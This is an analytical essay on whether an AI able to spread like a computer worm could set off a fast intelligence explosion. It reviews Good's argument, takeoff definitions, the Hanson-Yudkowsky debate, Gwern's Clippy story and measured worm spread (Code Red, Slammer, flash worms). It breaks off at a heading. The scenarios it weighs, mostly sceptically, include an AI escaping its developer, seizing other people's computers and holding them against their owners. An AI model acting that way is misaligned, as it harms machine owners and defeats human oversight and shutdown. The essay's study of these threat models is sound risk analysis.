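# Whether self-propagating software could produce a fast intelligence explosion

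## Spreading and getting smarter: the terms of the question

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network without anyone's help. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Worms have existed since the early 1970s, while the intelligence explosion is a hypothesis that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965 and researchers still dispute. Some writers reason that an AI system able to spread like a worm could gain so much computing power so quickly that increases in its capability would start to produce further increases.

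That inference goes from propagation to growth in capability. Propagation is growth in the number of machines running a program. Capability is the range and difficulty of the tasks an AI system can do. People describe sudden growth in either as "explosive", and using the same word for both makes the inference look stronger than it is.

### Worms, botnets and models

A version of Creeper that the engineer Ray Tomlinson wrote to copy itself between mainframe computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, is usually named as the first worm. Unlike a virus, a worm can spread without being carried inside another program or file, so a single copy can infect thousands of machines within minutes under favourable conditions, according to IEEE, the engineers' professional association.

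A botnet is a group of seized computers that someone controls together. A seized computer is one that a program uses without its owner's permission. The controller might, for example, order a hundred thousand home computers to request the same web page at once, until the site fails under the load. The owners may notice nothing because, according to IEEE's *Botnet*, each machine goes on working normally from their point of view. Worms are one way to seize computers, but criminals also assemble botnets with Trojans, malicious programs that pose as harmless ones, according to *Botnet*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST. A worm doesn't always create a botnet, because its author may keep no control over the copies.

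A conventional worm follows the instructions its programmer wrote, whereas a modern AI model's behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers called weights. The *Glossary* of NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's outputs in response to its inputs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, a model is a network of simple processing units, each weight is the strength of one connection between two units, and a learning algorithm adjusts those strengths when the model makes mistakes. Anyone who downloads the weights of DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model whose developer publishes them, gets the result of that learning as a set of files. Copying the files reproduces the weights exactly, so the thousandth copy of a model is no more capable than the first.

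Training sets a model's weights, and inference is the running of the finished model. A company trains a language model by putting enormous quantities of text through the network and correcting its predictions. Inference happens every time a customer asks the resulting chatbot a question. Training is often the most computing-intensive part of building a model, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. But running a model and improving it overlap somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to refinements after the main training run and to extra computation at the time of use. An unchanged set of weights can thus solve harder problems when it has more computing power for each one, so a program that acquired machines might gain some capability without retraining, provided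 it could make them work together on one problem.

### Good's machine

Later writers still start from the argument Good (1965) gave in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Yudkowsky (2013) reprints its central paragraph on the opening page of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones and declined to guess what principles they would use.

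"Unquestionably" is too strong for those premises. They establish that a better successor is possible, but not how much better it would be or how long it would take to build. Suppose the first machine improves on its designer by 10 points on some scale, its successor adds 5, the next adds 2.5, and so on. Every generation is better than the last, but the total gain never reaches 20. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter 2012) adopts a list of such obstacles from the philosopher David Chalmers, including diminishing returns, an upper limit to intelligence, and designs that no small change can improve even though much better ones exist. Good's argument also doesn't depend on how many machines there are. It requires only one machine that can design a better successor, so even a million copies of a machine that can't do this would not satisfy it.

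In the process Good had in mind, now called recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps make a better AI system, which then does the same. For example, a model might write part of the training software for its successor, which then writes better software for the model after that. People may do some of the work in each round, but the improvements must include the ability to improve AI systems. A chess program that gets stronger at chess gets no better at writing chess programs, so even rapid progress at chess is not recursive self-improvement.

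### How fast is fast

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human capability to far beyond it. Most writers would call a takeoff of hours or days fast and one of decades slow, but they draw the boundary in different places. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, uses the common terms "hard" and "soft" and says that no precise line divides them. *AI Takeoff*, a LessWrong entry, uses the same terms for longer time ranges. The philosopher Nick Bostrom adds a middle category in his book *Superintelligence*, which AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) takes as its starting point.

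| | Fast, or "hard" | Moderate | Slow, or "soft" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarma | minutes, hours or days | no such category | months or years |
| *AI Takeoff* | minutes, days or months | no such category | years or decades |
| Bostrom, in AI Impacts' summary | minutes to days | months or years | decades or centuries |

A six-month takeoff would be soft by Sarma's definition, moderate by Bostrom's and hard by the LessWrong entry's. Two people can therefore agree on a forecast but disagree on whether it is "fast", or use the same word for different forecasts. "Fast" is broadly used to mean hours to months and "slow" to mean years to decades, but any claim that depends on the difference needs to state the duration as well.

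The ranges in the table measure how long AI systems take to become much more capable. A worm can spread in minutes, but that is the time a program takes to reach more computers, and neither time can be inferred directly from the other. The comparison is tempting partly because a worm's spread falls at the very bottom of the table's ranges.

### Machines, effects and capability

Three quantities can increase suddenly in such a scenario: the number of machines running a program, the program's effect on the world, and its capability. Sarma's note is about the difference between the last two. He writes that takeoff speed refers to how fast the systems' level of intelligence changes, not to the changes people perceive around them. He attributes the confusion to the metaphor of an explosion or a nuclear chain reaction, which suggests violent disruption and so leads readers to expect visible upheaval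 from a fast takeoff.

Sarma also makes the more surprising claim that a hard takeoff would disrupt the world less than a soft one, because more intelligent systems would act with more information and skill. This assumes that the systems have the right goals from the start, which he states openly but does not try to prove. A reader can reject that assumption and still accept the distinction, which requires only that a system may become much more capable before it does anything outsiders notice.

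Other definitions blur this point. AI Impacts, a research group, describes takeoff by its effects, as something like AI's passage from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a test that measures effects directly: a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The test is practical because economists already estimate output, but it detects abrupt economic change from any source, not only from machine capability. When AI Impacts searched historical estimates for the fast pattern on longer timescales, it found an apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in a thousand years without ever having doubled in as few as four thousand. The records are sparse, but it also found a less certain case in the millennia before that, which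 agriculture probably caused.

The two can also diverge in the opposite direction. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into AI-driven and other parts, and points out that steady progress in the AI-driven part may hardly show in the total until late. In an invented example, the AI-driven part starts at a thousandth of world output and doubles every year while the rest stays constant. After seven years the whole economy is about 13 per cent larger. Over the next four it grows to 2.7 times that size, although the AI-driven part's growth rate has not changed.

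Capability is also easily mistaken for computing power. Hutter uses "speed explosion" for a rapid increase in computational resources and "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. He gives the example of a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe games, where an optimal strategy is easy to find. Once a program has that strategy, a computer a million times faster plays the same moves sooner but wins no more games. Hutter adds that in more complex settings extra computing power often leads to better decisions, but only if the algorithm makes good use of it, and many algorithms stop improving well short of the best possible result.

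Capability also has no natural unit, whereas machines can be counted. Hutter imagines a chess program whose score climbs steadily from 0 towards 1, where 1 is perfect play. Measuring the same program by 1/(1 − score) turns 0.9 into 10 and 0.99 into 100, so the curve rises towards infinity as the program nears perfection, even though its chess is the same on both scales. A curve that bends sharply upwards is therefore weak evidence of an intelligence explosion unless we also know which new tasks the system can do.

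### Three cases

A worm that spread to every computer on earth without ever changing might have a severe effect, if only because its copies would clog the networks they travel through. But its spread would not be an intelligence explosion, because its capability would never increase. Hutter makes the same point with bacteria, which survive and replicate very successfully without being very intelligent.

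A worm that has spread can, as a whole, do things that one copy could not. A botnet can flood a website, for example, and the same would be true of many other jobs that split into identical pieces. But this gain comes from the number of machines and does not improve the worm, which never produces a new version of itself. The case for counting this as getting smarter is stronger if the program that spreads is an AI model able to do research. Hutter considers a population of software minds in which all the extra computing power goes into adding members. He argues that each individual's intelligence stays bounded, though a larger society may produce more inventions in a given time, and an observer who treats the whole society as one organism might see an intelligence explosion in it. He is still doubtful. Ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, but it is not obvious that the effect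 continues without limit, and he sees no clear link between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and the quality of the result.

Suppose a model never leaves one data centre. Over a few weeks it improves its own training methods, helps to produce a successor and hands the work on, until the latest version far exceeds any human researcher. This is an intelligence explosion, and on Sarma's definition a fairly fast one, even though the number of machines is constant. If human engineers had achieved the same gains without help from AI, it would not have been an intelligence explosion, because the feedback that Good described would have been missing. Hutter thinks an explosion on fixed computing resources is implausible, even with better algorithms, though he offers this as a judgement and does not derive it. If he is right and a self-improving system would run short of computing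 power, a worm could matter a great deal as a way to acquire more of it suddenly.

A system that both spreads and improves still counts as an intelligence explosion, because of the improvement. Whether the spreading helps cause the explosion depends on the order of events. If a model becomes far more capable in its data centre and only then copies itself across the internet, the spreading is a consequence of the explosion and doesn't explain how it began. If a model of roughly human ability spreads first and uses the seized computers to make itself better, the spreading is one of the causes. The argument from worms holds only if events happen in this second order and the seized machines are of real use in AI research. *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), in a reading guide to Bostrom's book, sets out his rule of thumb that the rate of change in intelligence equals the effort applied to improving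 a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. By this rule, a million new machines raise the rate only to the extent that they add to the effort.

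## The argument that an AI could take over the internet's computers and then explode

The best-known version of the scenario in which an AI spreads first and improves afterwards comes from "Hard Takeoff", a December 2008 blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote it during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether a single AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called a "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and many of the comments they left on each other's posts.

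### A thousand processors and fifty years

Yudkowsky imagines a fairly sophisticated AI running on a cluster of a thousand processors. It is improving itself, but so slowly that the changes it has already planned would take another fifty years. It then takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet, and he thinks this might not require what people would call genius. An AI that earned money could rent the computers instead, so the argument doesn't depend on theft.

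Seizing the internet's computers would give the AI far more computing power to run its existing methods, and how much this helps depends on the methods. Yudkowsky would not fear Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense facts into a computer, even on a machine the size of the Moon. He contrasts the chess computer Deep Blue, which searched enormous numbers of positions, with its human opponent Garry Kasparov, who knew the regularities of the game. A search program must do exponentially more work to gain rank steadily, while people seem to gain rank roughly in proportion to the time they study. He suggests that an AI somewhere between the two might improve itself ten times as fast with 10,000 times the computing power. He offers this as a guess, without measurements to support it.

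A tenfold speedup would cut a fifty-year process to five years. That is a long time for a program to survive on other people's computers, and few people would call it an explosion. The speedup therefore can't support the conclusion that an AI would explode after taking over the internet's computers, unless it also changes how one improvement leads to the next.

### Adding uranium to the pile

Yudkowsky argues that seizing the internet's computers could set off an intelligence explosion, and compares the AI to a pile of uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that either split other atoms or escape from the pile. If each split causes 0.9 further splits on average, a hundred splits lead to 90, then to 81, and the reaction dies out after about a thousand in all. If the average is 1.1, the reaction grows. Adding uranium can raise the average above 1 without changing how the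 atoms behave, because each neutron has more uranium to cross before it escapes. Similarly, after the AI seizes the computers, any improvement to its code takes effect on 10,000 times as much computing power, so Yudkowsky expects it to lead to more improvements than it would have before.

The comparison holds only if the extra machines make each improvement lead to more new ones, which working faster doesn't do. If every ten discoveries lead to only nine more, an AI will run out of discoveries, and at ten times the speed it will run out ten times sooner. Yudkowsky's reason for expecting more than a speedup is plausible but incomplete. A change that makes code 5 per cent more efficient saves more computing power on ten million processors than on a thousand, but it is still a 5 per cent gain, and the next change may be harder to find.

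Yudkowsky conceded that seizing the internet's computers "isn't particularly recursive of itself", and claimed only that it could push an AI past the critical point if the AI was already improving slowly. The next day he allowed that an AI might use extra hardware so poorly that having a hundred times as much would not set off a fast intelligence explosion. He thought this less likely but could not rule it out.

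Yudkowsky also declined to predict the course of a takeoff mathematically, because sudden insights and bottlenecks would make any equation unreliable. A reader asked how he could then call a gradual takeoff unlikely. He replied that we don't need to know exactly where an asteroid will go to estimate how small a region it must pass through to hit the Earth. He thought a takeoff at a human pace was a similarly small target, since an AI's rate of improvement could be anything from almost nothing to extremely fast. This assumes that nothing keeps the rate near the human range, but an AI that depends on human engineers and human-built hardware might well stay in that range for some time.

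### "Everywhere moments later"

Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, made a much stronger claim about spreading, writing that a superhuman machine would be "everywhere moments later" once someone connected it to the internet. In 2014, commenters on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI, debated whether this was credible.

A sceptic who described himself as a layman compared the machine to the US National Security Agency. He didn't believe that the agency, even with its large staff and years of accumulated data, could take over the internet within moments of being ordered to. He thought a superintelligence might manage it within days. Others answered that all the preparation could happen before the machine was connected, which would leave transmission as the only delay. They added that petty criminals already assemble large botnets. One of them read "moments" as hyperbole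 and expected the machine to get out in minutes to hours.

The sceptic also doubted that stolen computers could do very demanding work. His example was the film *Avatar*, whose makers used 35,000 processor cores, 104 terabytes of memory and three petabytes of storage. Another commenter calculated that matching this would take 26,000 cheap home computers, with memory as the limiting factor. The commenter doubled this to 52,000 because a botnet that used its machines to the full would soon lose many of them. The largest reported botnets had as many as 30 million machines. Stolen capacity could therefore be very large, but a film is easy to divide among computers because they can work on its frames separately. The parts of a single AI system may need to exchange data constantly.

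Bandwidth was another difficulty. Even one of the claim's defenders doubted that an AI could copy its whole program and memories in seconds unless it started with something like a gigabit connection, though minutes seemed reasonable. At a gigabit per second, a 100-kilobyte worm takes less than a thousandth of a second to send, while a terabyte of weights takes more than two hours. The same commenter thought an AI might take control of the machines in moments, but would need a fair amount of time, and probably better hardware, to turn them into a distributed AI that could survive the loss of large parts of itself.

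Muehlhauser's claim is also about a machine that is already superhuman. Another commenter noted this when contrasting it with Yudkowsky's claim about the speed of self-improvement. The spreading Muehlhauser describes would happen after the machine became superhuman, so it could not explain how the machine became superhuman.

### An analogy and a causal argument

People easily confuse two arguments that go from worms to an intelligence explosion. The first is an analogy, which holds that because software can spread explosively and an AI is software, its intelligence could grow explosively too. The second is causal, and holds that an AI gets the computing power that drives its improvement by spreading.

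The analogy between a computer worm and an intelligence explosion fails on its own. A worm spreads quickly because each copy makes more copies. If the number of copies doubles every minute, one copy becomes more than a million in twenty minutes. But the copies are identical, so the speed of a worm's spread is not evidence that any version of a system can produce a better one.

The causal argument doesn't depend on any resemblance between the two kinds of growth. It depends on five premises:

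1. Software can reach most vulnerable machines on the internet in minutes.
2. An AI system can spread in the same way, with everything it needs to run.
3. The seized machines raise the system's capability.
4. Higher capability speeds up further improvement enough for the process to sustain itself.
5. Rounds of improvement are short enough to repeat before the system loses the machines.

The argument needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five only about a 33 per cent chance. The history of worms is good evidence for the first premise but provides much less evidence about the others.

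An intelligence explosion could happen even if this argument fails. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) focuses on an explosion through software alone, in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less. Developers can use an improved AI system for further research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Seizing computers would avoid that wait because the machines already exist. But an AI could do this on a large scale only once, because there is only one internet to take over.

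### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is existing computing power that an AI could use immediately. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes it as an abundance of cheap and powerful hardware for running AI, and argues that it would be undesirable on balance because it might let small or low-budget teams build a superintelligence. The argument from worms adds that a program could use this hardware without the owners' consent.

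*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) lists three routes to a hard takeoff: overhang, the rapid development of faster hardware, and the rapid development of smarter software. It counts only the software route as an intelligence explosion. A footnote raises the possibility that an AI able to get more hardware than its designers intended could probably get much or all of the world's hardware at once. This would follow if all computers had the same weaknesses. But the hardware most useful for AI tends to be in well-defended data centres, where a method that works on neglected home computers may fail.

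The size of the overhang depends on what has been holding AI back. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) gives an argument that he and Carl Shulman had presented in a talk. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will arrive when someone can just about afford a computer powerful enough to run it. There will be little spare computing power for more copies, and hardware growth will limit the explosion. If the obstacle is a lack of ideas, hardware will keep improving while researchers search, and will be far better than necessary by the time AI arrives. The AI could then immediately run in many copies, or in a faster or larger version. A late arrival therefore implies a larger overhang and a sharper takeoff. Sandberg finds it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

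His argument treats an AI's effective intelligence as proportional to its hardware, which implies a much larger gain than Yudkowsky's tenfold increase for 10,000 times the computing power. It is also hard to reconcile with Sandberg's reason for thinking that progress may be limited by ideas. Sandberg notes that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. He suggests that much of the research has to be done in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't achieve more than 1,000 working for ten. Ten thousand copies of an AI researcher would have the same problem, unless they also thought faster and got their experimental results sooner.

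How much a system gains by seizing machines depends on how many it can reach compared with how many it started on. A 10,000-fold gain on Yudkowsky's thousand processors requires ten million, which is fewer than the number of machines in the largest botnets mentioned in the 2014 dispute. A system that started on 100,000 would need a billion. Companies now build their most capable models on very large clusters of specialised chips, so a jump of this size is harder to achieve than it looked in 2008, even though more computers are online.

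*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, rejects an intelligence explosion on the grounds that improving algorithms is too difficult to cause one, so an AI would mainly need faster hardware and better data. If that's true, it partly supports the argument from worms, because a worm could suddenly supply the machines an AI lacks. But the paper adds that the difficulty of getting hardware and data depends on the environment as well as on the AI's intelligence, and that an explosion would be cut short if the difficulty rose as the AI improved. This might well happen with seized computers, because an AI would take the easy ones first, leaving those with better defences.

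### Hanson's objections

Most of Hanson's objections in 2008 bear on the fourth premise, that improvement can sustain itself. One draws on the career of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and whose team built computer tools partly to help it build better tools. In 1968 the team gave a famous demonstration of the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding. His tools had apparently not made the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson thinks this is because useful tools require thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community. Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its own resources or design. An AI that rewrites its own code changes the system doing the rewriting, whereas Engelbart's mouse didn't improve his engineers'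 brains.

Hanson also argued that feedback is common and usually undramatic. In a growing economy, dozens of factors speed one another up, yet the result is normally exponential growth, with only rare jumps to a faster rate. A model of two factors that speed each other up can easily produce infinite growth if it leaves out diminishing returns. A fast intelligence explosion would require a feedback loop much stronger than the effects that slow it down, the most basic of which is that people make the easiest improvements first.

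Yudkowsky answered that many diminishing returns in human economies come from causes such as poor incentives and regulation, which would not affect a single mind. He added that Microsoft and Google did achieve the explosive growth in demand that many failed companies had promised, so no universal law rules it out. Hanson agreed that some things explode, but argued that being able to model an explosion is little evidence that one will happen. For the seizure scenario, I think the evidence they exchanged favours Hanson, because extra processors do not make the remaining improvements easier to find. But this shows only that the strength of the feedback loop matters, and neither of them had measured it.

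They also disagreed about what kind of reasoning to trust. Hanson wanted to test theories on familiar cases before applying them to the distant future. Yudkowsky asked which theories could have been tested before humans existed and then used to predict the effects of human intelligence. Hanson conceded that an observer at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict them. The example is a good reason not to rule out a foom, but it doesn't make any particular account of one more likely.

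Hanson called locality, the idea that one AI could leave all the others behind, "the real sticking point". He distinguished an AI's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the many small pieces of knowledge it accumulates. If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and developers share that content, the whole industry might grow quickly without any one project getting far ahead. Hanson estimated that an AI able to take over the world would need roughly the capacity of all the world's people, some ten billion times that of one human. Twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI's effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, which he considered nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence was mostly architecture and that AIs with different designs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned.

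Neither prediction describes modern AI very well. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence, and today's language models come much closer to that method than he expected. But he also said that AI would need to inherit a vast amount of human content, and language models do learn from enormous quantities of human writing. Yudkowsky had expected a well-designed AI to need much less data than a person.

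Seized computers could give one AI a lead even if developers shared everything they knew. Hanson's own list of conditions that help one competitor dominate includes a resource worth much more than it takes to seize and defend. Yudkowsky applied this to computers in a comment. Many AIs can use the same good design, he argued, but an AI that took all the poorly defended machines on the internet might then defend them against the other AIs. It might still be unable to defend them against their owners.

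The length of the takeoff therefore matters. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to expect that an AI could go from weak and unnoticed to taking over the world within a few weeks. Yudkowsky later wrote that his core argument would still hold if this took two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping the project secret for two years would be difficult, "but hardly unheard-of". That answer is fair for a project inside one laboratory but much less convincing for a system running on millions of other people's computers, whose owners can switch them off or wipe them.

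A more recent objection is that testing takes time. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that a fast takeoff requires both a large benefit from intelligence and a short timescale, and that the need for experiments limits both. However intelligent an AI is, it has to test ideas when it is uncertain which will work, and physical tests can be slow. The paper also sets an upper limit on the benefit by comparing how well a more and a less intelligent system can predict the results of untested ideas. If perfect prediction scores 1 and the less intelligent system scores 0.1, greater intelligence can speed up the search by at most ten times. The paper makes an exception for digital domains, where tests may be quick, although the upper limit still applies. Much AI research falls under this exception, but experiments that require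 training a large model can still take a long time.

### Clippy and the machines others took first

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, wrote the short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* to show how a hard takeoff might happen with only the kinds of AI known in 2022. An experimental model, later called Clippy, escapes from a technology company and rents more than a hundred times its original computing power. It then spreads to about a billion devices in fifteen minutes and gains more than 10,000 times the computing power.

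In the story, Clippy takes up 50 terabytes, so most of the devices can run only much smaller versions of it. Poor connections between the rented machines make training a new model from scratch impractical, so Clippy uses the machines to search through possible plans and solutions instead. Gwern estimates that ten times more computing power for search might raise a 50 per cent chance of success to 75 per cent. Even with a billion devices, the copies need several hours to exchange what they have learned in each round.

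Most of the devices then work on training a much larger successor. Gwern acknowledges that this would normally take even the largest botnet so long that people would shut the botnet down before it finished. In the story, Clippy has discovered a better training method that reduces decades of work to days. So even in the story, the takeover is not enough to cause the explosion, because Clippy also needs a major research breakthrough within about a week.

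A critic on LessWrong objected that Gwern had imagined a world with only one actor. The critic argued that people with more time and skill have already infected the machines that are easy to infect, and that if a general AI could learn to find new weaknesses, thousands of specialised programs would have found them long before. By then, the critic said, someone would have already hacked or patched any machine worth taking over.

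Some commenters disputed this. One replied that general models sometimes beat specialised ones, citing GPT-2, an early language model that set records on many language tasks for which others had built dedicated systems. This commenter accepted that one engineer was unlikely to create Clippy in a world without comparable specialised models, but thought a major corporate or state project might well produce a general model with no specialised rival of similar size. Another commenter pointed out that intelligence agencies buy knowledge of weaknesses and keep it secret, so a weakness can remain open long after someone has found it.

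The critic's objection makes it less likely that a new AI would find a huge number of machines that are easy to take over. Less capable programs would probably attack those machines first, and each attack would give the owners a reason to repair them before a more capable AI arrived. The objection does not rule out a takeover, since a new AI might find weaknesses that everyone else had missed.

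## How fast worms spread and why the growth stops

Researchers measured several worms as they spread, and the results bear directly on the first premise, that software can reach most vulnerable machines on the internet in minutes. A simple equation fits the measurements well and explains why a worm's growth is explosive at first but soon stops.

### The logistic model

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived the equation for a worm that searches for new machines at random. Let i be the share of all vulnerable machines that already have the worm. At the start of the outbreak, one infected machine finds K other vulnerable machines per hour. Later, some of the machines it finds already have the worm. When 30 per cent of them do, 30 per cent of its finds are useless, so it infects only 0.7K new machines per hour. In general it infects K(1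 − i). Multiplying this by the share of machines doing the searching gives the rate at which the infected share grows:

di/dt = K·i·(1 − i)

Suppose there are 1,000 vulnerable machines and K is 2. When ten machines have the worm, they infect about 20 more an hour. When 500 have it, the rate is 500 an hour, because half of the vulnerable machines they find are already infected. When 990 have it, the rate is back to about 20 an hour, because 99 out of every 100 they find are already infected.

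While i is small, 1 − i is almost 1 and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of about 0.69/K. The rate of new infections peaks when half the vulnerable machines have the worm, then falls as i approaches 1. This is logistic growth, and the same equation describes an epidemic in a closed population where everyone is equally likely to infect everyone else.

Recursive self-improvement would require later versions to do better than earlier ones, but K never rises in this model. Each copy of a worm infects fewer new machines as the worm spreads, because fewer targets remain.

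The model also assumes that nobody repairs a machine during the outbreak, that an infected machine stays infected, and that every copy works equally fast. None of these assumptions is quite true, but two worms from the early 2000s followed the curve closely for much of their spread.

### Code Red and Slammer

Code Red attacked web servers that ran Microsoft software. On 19 July 2001 it infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours, according to *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002). Staniford and his colleagues estimated K at about 1.8 per hour from connection attempts that reached one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service. A separate count by CAIDA (2001), an internet measurement centre in San Diego, supports their estimate. CAIDA reported a peak of more than 2,000 new infections a minute, and the model predicts about 2,700 with that K and 359,000 vulnerable machines.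 A limit in the worm's code made it stop spreading at midnight UTC, but the number of infected machines had stopped rising a few hours earlier, when the worm had already found most of the servers it was going to find.

A version released six days earlier spread much less because a programming error made its copies all try the same addresses. Extra copies found hardly anything new, so the number of infections grew only linearly and stayed small. Exponential growth therefore requires copies that do different work.

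Code Red became active again on 1 August, but K was only about 0.7. The program had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that there were fewer targets, a little under 40 per cent as many as in July. Owners had apparently repaired the rest in 11 days. K falls when vulnerable machines are rarer because a copy that tries addresses at random wastes more attempts. Repairs therefore slow a worm as well as reducing the number of machines it can reach.

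Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software on 25 January 2003, spread far faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) provides the main measurements and compares Slammer with Code Red.

| | Code Red | Slammer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the program | about 4 kilobytes | 376 bytes |
| Machines infected | more than 359,000 | at least 75,000 |
| Early growth rate, K | about 1.8 per hour | about 7 per minute |
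| Published doubling time | about 37 minutes | about 8.5 seconds |
| Time to reach most vulnerable machines | less than 14 hours | less than 10 minutes |

Slammer's program was about as long as a sixty-word paragraph. It sent out copies as fast as each infected machine's internet connection allowed, whereas Code Red spent most of its time waiting for replies from the addresses it tried. On average, a machine infected with Slammer tried about 4,000 addresses a second. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so if 75,000 of them belonged to vulnerable machines, each infected machine would reach a vulnerable one about once in 57,000 attempts, or every 14 seconds. This is fairly close to the measured rate, and the true number of vulnerable machines was probably higher than 75,000.

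Going from one infected machine to 75,000 takes about 16.2 doublings, or about 2.3 minutes at the published doubling time of 8.5 seconds. That doubling time is probably too long. If each infected machine finds seven others a minute (K = 7), it finds one every 8.6 seconds, but each new machine starts searching immediately, so the total more than doubles in that time. In the logistic model, a K of 7 per minute implies a doubling time of 5.9 seconds, which cuts the 2.3 minutes to 1.6. The curve that Moore, Paxson and colleagues fitted in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) has a K of 6.7 per minute, which also supports the shorter time. The 37-minute doubling time for Code Red may be too long for the same reason, since a K of 1.8 per hour implies 23 minutes.

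The last part of the outbreak was slower than the model predicts. With a K of 7 per minute, Slammer should have infected 90 per cent of 75,000 machines in under two minutes. Moore and colleagues say only that it passed 90 per cent within ten. Their data fit the curve extremely well at first, but then the growth in traffic slowed abruptly. After about three minutes the copies were together trying more than 55 million addresses a second, and much of the network could carry no more traffic. New copies had to compete with old ones for connections, and some networks failed under the load. The basic equation leaves out this limit on network capacity, which a faster worm would reach sooner.

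The ten-minute figure is an estimate. Because of an error in how Slammer chose addresses, many copies never contacted the networks the researchers were monitoring, so the researchers could not count infected machines directly in the first few minutes. They estimated the worm's progress from the traffic that did arrive. In the first half hour they recorded 74,856 infected addresses, which they treat as a minimum.

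Many sites began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the networks but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Moore and his co-authors concluded that only automatic defences could stop a worm this fast. This is the most important finding from Slammer for the argument about AI, because it means that people can respond only after the machines are infected.

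### Flash worms

Code Red and Slammer both wasted nearly all their attempts on addresses where there was nothing to infect. Before Slammer appeared, Staniford and colleagues had described a hypothetical worm that would waste very few. They estimated that this "flash worm" could infect almost all vulnerable servers on the internet in less than thirty seconds.

Their example uses a flaw that affects about 26 per cent of the 12.6 million web servers then on the internet, or some three million. If every copy infects ten more machines, seven rounds are enough to reach all three million. They calculated that a 5-kilobyte program could send ten copies of itself over a slow connection in about three seconds. Seven rounds would then take 21 seconds, which leaves a few seconds for delays.

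The calculation assumes that the attacker has a list of all likely targets in advance, starts from machines with fast connections, and uses a small program and a flaw that owners have not yet repaired. It also leaves out interference between copies, which the paper describes as difficult to analyse. This omission is serious because congestion slowed Slammer within minutes. Jose Nazario had already complained in 2001 that people who accepted the idea "don't understand basic elements of dynamics", in a message quoted in *Flash Worms and congestion* (Staniford, 2001).

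In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (2004), written after Slammer, Staniford, Moore and colleagues said they had "grossly over-estimated" how long a flash worm would take to spread. They simulated a flash version of Slammer using measured internet delays and the rates at which real worms had delivered copies. It reached 95 per cent of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds. Using real delivery rates partly answers the objection about congestion, but the result still comes from a simulation.

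Both estimates cover machines that anyone on the internet can contact directly. They don't show how quickly a worm could spread among computers behind firewalls, which the logistic model also ignores. For the argument about AI, the number of machines a worm can reach matters much more than whether it spreads in ten minutes or half a second, since people wouldn't have time to intervene in either case.

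### The ceiling

A worm can infect only machines with a weakness it can exploit. When i reaches 1 in the equation, the worm has infected every vulnerable machine, but these may be a tiny part of the internet. Slammer's targets were computers without a patch that Microsoft had released about six months earlier. Code Red infected 359,000 machines, almost all of its targets, but that is less than 3 per cent of the 12.6 million web servers in the flash-worm example.

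Some other worms infected many more machines. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists 17 major worms from 1999 to 2017. ILOVEYOU infected about 50 million machines in 2000, but it needed people to open an email attachment. Conficker, the largest worm on the list that did not need this kind of help, infected about ten million machines from 2008.

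Conficker therefore reached roughly the size that Yudkowsky's example requires. But the measurements of spread in minutes come from Slammer, which infected less than a hundredth as many machines, so they don't show that a worm of Conficker's size could grow as quickly.

### Why large worms became rare

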